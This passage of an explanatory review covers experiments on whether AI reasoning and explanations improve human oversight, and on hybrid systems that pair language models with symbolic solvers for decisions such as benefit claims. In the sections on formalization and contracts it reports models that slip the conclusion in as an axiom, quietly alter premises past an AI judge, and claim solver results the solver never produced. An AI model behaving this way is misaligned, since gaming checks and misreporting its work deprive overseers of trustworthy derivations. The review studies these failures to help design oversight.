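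People in all three groups made good use of what they knew, but those who saw reasoning gained significantly less from that knowledge. They also agreed with the AI about four percentage points more often on the last 20 candidates, when they had better information than it did. Neither deciding alone first nor knowing exactly what information the AI lacked prevented this. The length of the reasoning had no detectable effect on how often people agreed with the AI.

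The effect on accuracy is modest, and part of it may come from how Chen and colleagues measured it. They calculated each group's gain by comparing its accuracy on the last 20 candidates with its accuracy on the first 20. Following the AI was usually sensible for the first 20, and people who saw reasoning followed it slightly more often. They may therefore have gained less partly because they started with higher accuracy.

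These participants, too, read edited reasoning instead of a raw trace. Chen and colleagues had a model rewrite Gemini's reasoning and, for the longer version, told it to give three reasons supporting the final decision. The result resembles Palod's supporting explanation more than a full trace, which often includes statements of doubt and revisions. Commercial products also show edited versions, so the experiment is a reasonable test of how what users see affects them, but it can't show that unedited reasoning would have the same effect.

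### Contradictions, sources and a confident tone

Some features of an explanation do help people reject wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, and noticed that they looked for sources to check and became suspicious when an explanation contradicted itself. The researchers then gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers from an imaginary model called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources.

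Explanations made people rely more on answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people rely more on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and less on wrong ones. When an explanation contradicted itself, people relied less on wrong answers than when they saw a consistent explanation or none. An explanation would contradict itself if, for example, it gave the number of Olympic Games held in a city as two and then listed three dates.

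The finding about sources supports linking each fact in a derivation trace to a page in the file. The finding about contradictions is harder to use. Kim and colleagues relied on contradictions that models had produced on their own, so the questions with contradictory explanations may have differed from the others in ways that also made people cautious. Developers also don't control when contradictions appear, and as models write more consistently, readers will lose this clue even if the answers are still sometimes wrong.

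Readers also respond to much less informative cues, such as how confident the model sounds. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people check factual claims with the help of a model whose reasoning was either sound or contained a planted flaw. To some of the reasoning they added a sentence in which the model expressed either confidence or hesitation. People accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. The added sentence made a larger difference, with people accepting 96% of answers when the model expressed confidence and 84% when it expressed hesitation.

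The 86% doesn't measure overreliance, because a reader can be right to accept an answer that follows flawed reasoning. In Sun and colleagues' example, the reasoning includes the false claim that Miami is in California, but the answer is still correct: Miami isn't on the West Coast, because it lies on the Atlantic. The experiment is better evidence about tone, and its result is consistent with Gönül's finding on confident wording.

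### Logic questions where explanations helped most

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports the strongest result in favour of explanations. The researchers gave 80 people ten logic questions from the law school entrance test, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that six answers were right and four were wrong. Twenty people saw only the answers. The others also saw ChatGPT-5's explanation, an expert-written explanation from Bansal's experiments, or the probability the model gave each option.

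| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers corrected | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and an expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The model's explanations helped on both counts, and oversight requires both. People corrected 47.5% of the wrong answers but may have rejected more, because a correction also required choosing the right option. The group that saw these explanations was also the only one to score above the AI's 60%.

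Of the 24-point improvement over seeing answers alone, 16 points came from people accepting more right answers and 8 from their correcting more wrong ones. Greater trust alone doesn't explain those 8 points, because it would have led people to correct fewer wrong answers.

With 20 people in each group, a few unusually good participants could have noticeably changed the results. Cohen and colleagues print the same test statistic for accuracy and for corrections, so one of the two is probably a copying mistake. Separate tests confirm that accuracy was higher with the model's explanations than in each of the other groups. The improvement in corrections, 38 of 80 against 22 of 80, matters more for oversight but is less certain.

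Surprisingly, the model's explanations did better than the expert-written ones, perhaps because of how the wrong answers were explained. Bansal and colleagues knew which answers were wrong and tried to make the explanations for them as convincing as the others. ChatGPT-5's explanations were for its own mistakes, and a bad step may have been easier to see. If so, readers would benefit less from a model whose explanations of wrong answers were more convincing.

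The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing panel in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people answered 37.0% of the puzzles correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. The explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy. In a second experiment with 100 people, all the groups with AI help scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, and explanations made no significant difference. People who read a language model's explanation corrected only 16.2% of its wrong answers, the lowest rate of any group, though the differences between groups narrowly missed significance.

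### Why the results differ

One reason is that people can check the reasoning in some tasks but not in others. In a logic question, the argument and the passage it refers to are both in words on the same screen. In Lim's experiment, readers could redo the arithmetic, and they noticed more than 90% of the errors. Palod's participants couldn't do most of the physics, and even with a full trace they stopped only 46% of the wrong answers. Checking a verbal account of a visual pattern means translating every sentence back into shapes, which may take as long as solving the puzzle. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they make an answer easier to verify. Lim's readers also knew they were looking for errors, whereas a clerk processing routine claims may not be looking for them.

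The task can't be the whole explanation, because Fernandes and Cohen both used logic questions from the same kind of test, with GPT-5 supplying the reasoning, and got different results. Their participants started from different levels:

| Experiment | AI alone | People shown only the answer | People also shown reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science exam, 125 people | 50% | 53.1% | 60.5% (full trace) |
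| Logic questions, 559 people | 50% | 61.8% | 61.1% (summary) |
| Logic questions, 80 people | 60% | 48.5% | 72.5% (explanation) |

The scores in the first row are not directly comparable with the others because they are for judging answers right or wrong, where guessing gives 50%. But reasoning helped in the two experiments where people did poorly with the answer alone. In Cohen's experiment, people would have scored higher by accepting every answer. In Fernandes's, they already did better than the AI, perhaps because they could question it as much as they liked.

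Palod's results show the same pattern within one experiment. Among people who said they knew the answer to a problem immediately, 80% of judgments were correct with the answer alone and 64% with a full trace. Among those who said they couldn't solve it, the figures were 47% and 59%. These subgroups are small and based on self-ratings. Skilled readers who saw no reasoning still scored best, so the pattern is no reason for an office to look for less skilled clerks. The results suggest that reasoning does more to bring weak readers up to a moderate level than to improve good ones.

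The high error rates also affect the comparison. In the experiments in the table, the AI was wrong 40% or 50% of the time because the researchers chose to include questions it got wrong. When the error rate is 50%, trusting the AI more does not in itself improve readers' results, so the gain in Palod's experiment must come from readers getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. At 40%, extra trust helps slightly even if readers learn nothing from the reasoning.

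The kind of error may matter more than how often it occurs. In the logic and arithmetic experiments, the mistake was in the argument, whether the model had made it or the researchers had inserted it, so a careful reader could find it. In Chen's experiment, the reasoning could be sensible given only a candidate's education and experience, but the recommendation was wrong because of a fact the model had never seen. Reading the argument more carefully wouldn't have revealed the error, and people who saw the argument gave their own knowledge less weight. A clerk who knows about the partner's job is in the same position when the model writes four sound sentences about an income of 1,380.

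## Systems that join a language model to a symbolic reasoner

Hybrid systems use a language model to turn text, such as a carer's letter, into facts and rules, and a symbolic component, such as a rule engine, to work out the decision. The rule engine can't read the letter itself, but it is included because it keeps an exact record of what caused its answer, which a language model does not.

### Three stages and one trace

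Most hybrids have this design:

```
Stage 1  Translate   A language model turns text into formal facts and rules.
Stage 2  Derive      A solver or proof checker draws the conclusion.
                     The derivation trace covers this stage only.
Stage 3  Explain     A language model or a template puts the result into prose.
```

The trace starts from whatever facts the language model produced and ends before anyone rewrites the result as prose. In some systems, people write the rules in advance and the model supplies only the facts. In others, the model writes both, so it can mistranslate a rule as well as a fact.

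*Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning assistant with all three stages. In its example, a parent wants to go shopping, cook dinner and take the children to a match, and the current plan includes the match. The parent asks how to find time to cook. A language model translates this into a formal question about the cooking goal, a planning program finds that cooking is possible only without the match, and a language model replies that the parent would need to cancel the match. If the parent had asked about ordering dinner and the model had translated this as cooking dinner, the planning program would have answered the wrong question just as exactly.

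Joining a language model to a symbolic reasoner became popular in 2023. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought*, by Lyu and colleagues, the model writes its solution partly in code or another formal language, and a separate program runs it to get the answer. The formal steps therefore produce the answer, whereas the steps in an ordinary reasoning trace may not. *Logic-LM* (2023) has the model translate a problem for a solver and claims faithful reasoning "as long as the problem formulation is correct". If the formulation is wrong, the trace still accurately records what the solver did, but the solver has solved a different problem.

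*LINC* (2023) uses a language model to translate problems into first-order logic, the standard logic of "all", "some", "and" and "not", and a prover to work out what follows. It improved results in nearly every setting its developers tried. Its mistakes differed greatly in type and frequency from those of chain-of-thought reasoning, since the translation introduced new errors while the prover removed others.

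### Ten facts, each 97% likely to be right

Suppose a benefit depends on ten facts about the claimant, the rules are correct, and the language model extracts each fact correctly 97% of the time, with independent errors.

```
All ten facts right     0.97^10               = 74%
Exactly one wrong       10 × 0.03 × 0.97^9    = 23%
Two or more wrong                             =  3%
Derivation valid                              = 100%
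```

The engine applies the rules correctly in every claim, so every derivation is valid, including the 26% that start from at least one false fact. A false fact doesn't always change the decision. For example, a carer recorded at 42 hours instead of 40 still qualifies. But the typical faulty trace has one false fact among nine true ones, and nothing in the trace identifies the false one. For all ten facts to be right in 99% of claims, the model would need to get each one right 99.9% of the time.

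Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster in a few claims, for example because some letters are barely legible, more of the other claims will be free of errors. The survey *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that LINC makes several translations and takes a majority vote. If a system read each letter three times in this way and the readings were independent, at least two would be wrong about a given fact only 0.26% of the time, and 97% of claims would have ten correct facts. But a model that misreads a sentence once will probably misread it again, and if all three readings make the same mistakes, that share stays at 74%.

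*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) reports that voting can preserve such shared errors. It proposes having the model translate the text into two formal languages with different structures, and accepting a translation only if the two versions match. The languages must differ enough that the model doesn't repeat its mistake, but be similar enough that correct versions can still match.

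### Comparing the premises with the text

Here are three sentences from an invented claimant's letter, with the premises a model might produce:

| Letter | Premise in the trace | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| "Between us, my sister and I look after Mum for about 40 hours a week." | The claimant gives 40 hours of care a week. | Two people share the 40 hours |
| "I may move in with her next month." | The claimant lives with the person she cares for. | A possibility has become a fact |
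| Nothing | The household has no savings. | The model added it |
| "My husband has just started a job." | None | The model left it out |

A clerk who only checks that each step follows from the one before will find none of these faults. The step from 40 hours to "full-time carer", for example, is valid because 40 is more than 35. To catch the first three faults, the clerk has to check each premise against the letter. The fourth is a missing fact, which has no line in the trace, so the clerk has to start from the letter and check that its relevant facts appear in the premises.

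*Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) describes a similar procedure for an AI judge. For each formal statement, the judge must first copy the source text that the statement represents, or write that there is none. It then checks for errors such as a lost negation, a wrong number, a reversed if–then or a possibility turned into a fact. A separate check covers omissions. An office could print the same quotations next to the premises so that the clerk wouldn't have to search the letter for them. But a quotation that left out "Between us" would hide the mistake, so the clerk would still need the full letter.

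If the clerk corrects 80% of the wrong facts and introduces no errors, 99.4% of facts end up correct, and all ten facts are correct in 94% of claims. If the clerk checks only the derivation steps, that share stays at 74%, however careful the clerk is.

### Valid proofs of the wrong thing

A solver will reject a formula with a missing bracket but not one with "some" in place of "all", because, as *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) points out, errors of meaning still obey the grammar of the formal language. These errors are also more likely in ordinary prose, including most claimants' letters, which use more varied language and leave their logical structure unstated. In *From Hypothesis to Premises* (2025), GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 translated explicit logic well, but their results dropped sharply on texts with these features.

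The most detailed evidence comes from *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), which tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems in English. The models had to translate the premises into axioms, statements that a proof takes as given, and prove or disprove a conclusion in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. When a model did the translation and the proof together and was free to choose its answer, 94% to 98% of its definite answers were correct. When it couldn't find a proof, it usually reported that instead of forcing one.

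The results were worse when the model had to finalize its translation first and then write the proof without changing the axioms. In 909 attempts, GPT-5 broke this rule 107 times by adding axioms. An AI judge classified 105 of these cases and found that in 59 of them the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Lean accepts such a proof because the conclusion follows from itself.

One problem had the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion that it won the most medals at the last summer Olympics. The text didn't say that those games took place in Tokyo. The two models dealt with the gap differently:

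| | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise as translated | The US won the most medals in Tokyo | The US won the most medals at the last Olympics |
| How it proved the conclusion | Added the conclusion as an axiom | The premise already stated the conclusion |
| Final answer | Uncertain | True |
| What exposes the problem | Comparing the axioms before and after the proof | Comparing the premise with the English text |

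DeepSeek-R1's answer matched the answer key, so its score did not reveal the problem, and the AI judge missed the altered premise. The model's reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". Here the change is harmless, since most readers would supply the missing link themselves. A model that did the same with benefit claims might translate "I look after my mother" as "the claimant is a full-time carer" because the rule requires one. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones probably translate better, but a valid proof would be no more likely to reveal their remaining errors.

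A formal check can also miss a mistake because the language model copied it into the formal statement used for the check. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave GPT-5.5 and two other models written requirements along with programs, 903 of which were faulty. The models wrote specifications, which are formal statements of what a program should do, and a checker tested the programs against them. Some faulty programs passed because the specification was too weak to rule out the fault. Others passed because the specification described what the program did instead of what was required. More elaborate prompting did not fully solve this.

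An office could have the same problem if it showed a model the old rules while asking it to formalise the new law. The model might copy the 35-hour threshold from Rule 2 into its version of the law. The checker would then confirm that Rule 2 agrees with that version, even if the actual law sets a different threshold.

### Can a machine compare the premises with the text?

Automatic comparison would spare the clerk a lot of work. In *The Faithfulness Gap*, Mohammad and Sheikh (2026) tested several methods on 2,183 pairs of mathematical statements in English and Lean. Lean's check that a statement is well formed caught 41.2% of the translations that had changed the meaning, and an AI judge caught 63.3%. Their own method examines what a formal statement implies and what implies it, then compares the results with what the English version should imply. It caught 89.6% and wrongly flagged 3.0%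 of the good translations.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) introduced a harder test for AI judges, with long sentences and 1,000 formulas that each contained one planted error. The best judge accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but about half of the wrong ones. The judges were small models that anyone can download, so the leading models might do much better.

Clark and Katz's own tool made no mistakes on that test. It uses a hand-built grammar of English to work out which formulas a sentence could mean, and a solver to check whether the model's formula matches one of them. They also used the tool to screen questions, accepting an answer only if the tool had certified every premise. Every accepted answer was correct, but on three collections of problems only 25.5%, 56.7% and 70.2% of the questions passed the screening. An office that screened claims this way would send those that didn't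 pass to a clerk.

The grammar can also allow readings that people would not accept. The tool accepted "no A is P" as a translation of sentences of the form "some A is not P". Under that translation, "some claims are not payable" would become "no claims are payable".

### When people check only the statement

Mathematicians can have a machine check every step of a proof, so that people check only what the proof claims to prove. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports the largest example so far, a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem gives a complete list of these groups, which are the building blocks of finite groups, the structures that describe symmetry. The original proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. *The Classification of Finite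 Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that Lean's kernel, the core program that checks proofs, verified every logical step.

To trust the result, a reader needs to check only the final theorem, the definitions it uses and the axioms it depends on (which Lean can list), not all 43.1 million lines. If an agent mistranslated an intermediate result, the later steps would either fail or still prove the theorem, so the mistake couldn't make the final statement false. In a benefit claim, however, all ten facts are premises, and a mistake in any of them can change the decision.

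The definitions need as much care as the theorem. For example, the list includes 26 exceptional groups, called sporadic groups. If someone had defined a sporadic group as any finite simple group that doesn't fit the other families, Lean would accept a very short proof that the list is complete, but the theorem would be worthless because it would be true by definition.

Even familiar symbols can have unexpected definitions. *FormalRx* (2026) gives the example that 3 − 5 = 0 in Lean's natural numbers, which don't go below zero. With that arithmetic, a rule that subtracts rent from income would treat a household whose rent exceeds its income by 200 a month as breaking even.

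People also miss errors in formal statements, including ones that researchers used as the correct answers. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found statements in a mathematics benchmark that left out part of the original problem or added a helpful assumption. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026), an audit of a benchmark for verified programs, found 21 problems where the reference specification was based on a misreading of the text.

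Trying to prove things about a statement can reveal errors that reading it does not. *AuXSpec* (2026) compared human review with attempted proof on 300 reference problems. Of the 14 problems with specification errors, only three were caught by both methods. Axiom's work likewise exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published mathematics, along with many minor ones.

### Why law and medicine are harder

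Mathematicians agree on a definition that settles whether something is a finite simple group, but legal premises depend on how people interpret a text, which may not settle the question. *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) took 400 examples from a collection of real confidentiality agreements, each labelled by whether the contract supported or contradicted a statement, and relabelled them by strict logic. In 89 of them, a definite label became "neutral" because the conclusion needed an assumption that the contract didn't state.

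For example, one contract allowed the recipient to use information only "for the purpose for which it was disclosed". A lawyer might conclude that the recipient can use it only for purposes stated in the agreement. That follows only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, which the clause doesn't guarantee. Two annotators with training in formal reasoning agreed on 81% of labels, and most of their disagreements were about whether the text was sufficient to support the conclusion. A proof checker can't settle the matter when trained people disagree about which assumptions a contract permits.

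Medical premises can be just as contentious, because they depend on evidence that changes. The specialists who graded MYCIN's prescriptions often disagreed about which were acceptable. A hybrid system could apply one specialist's rules without error and still produce a prescription that another would reject.

The contract study also found that models filled gaps with their own assumptions. One translation of a clause about returning materials on request added permissions and continuing obligations that the clause didn't contain. In another failure, the models skipped the solver altogether. When asked to classify examples by running it, they often reported a definite result where the real solver returned "neutral". This happened in 15.3% of cases for the best model and 52.5% for the worst.

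The models' own answers matched the labels more often than the solver's did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0%, compared with 74.5% for the solver. That could be a good reason to use the model's answer, but it doesn't justify presenting that answer as a derivation. An office that wants a derivation trace has to take it directly from the solver.

The same researchers make a promising suggestion for cases where the solver can't reach a definite answer. The solver could find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question and show them to a lawyer. In the carer case, it might report that the claimant qualifies if night-time care counts towards the 35 hours. The lawyer would then need to answer one specific question instead of reviewing the whole file.

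### Few tests with readers

Several projects have built hybrid systems that explain decisions but have not yet tested how well people use the explanations. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) combines a symbolic record of a robot's experience with prose from a language model, and acknowledges that a user study would give a fuller evaluation. *Explaining Hitori Puzzles* (2025) uses a language model to explain a solver's proofs and says its human studies are forthcoming.

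Fouilhé and colleagues ran a user study of their planning assistant in which members of the public used the planner either through a conversation with language models or through an interface with template explanations. The researchers looked at what participants thought of the system and whether it helped them with the planning task. In an earlier pilot, people had struggled to think of questions and used the explanations less than intended, so the researchers added suggested questions. The comparison tests whether conversation helps people plan, not whether they notice when a language model has mistranslated one of their goals.

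*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025) is a preliminary study comparing people's trust in a symbolic solver's plans with their trust in a language model's plans, which can be wrong. Higher trust alone would not show that people oversee the planners better.

No published experiment seems to have planted mistranslated premises in a hybrid system's output and counted how many people caught them. Such an experiment could show one group only the decision, a second group the derivation trace, and a third group the premises next to quotations from the source. The maze studies suggest that the third group would do best, because it could check the premises with the least effort. The second group might do worse than the first. Wang and colleagues warn in *Know Your Limits* that people may rely too much on output that looks formal, and Dijkstra's participants thought a problem was easier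 when an expert system's advice came as IF–THEN rules.
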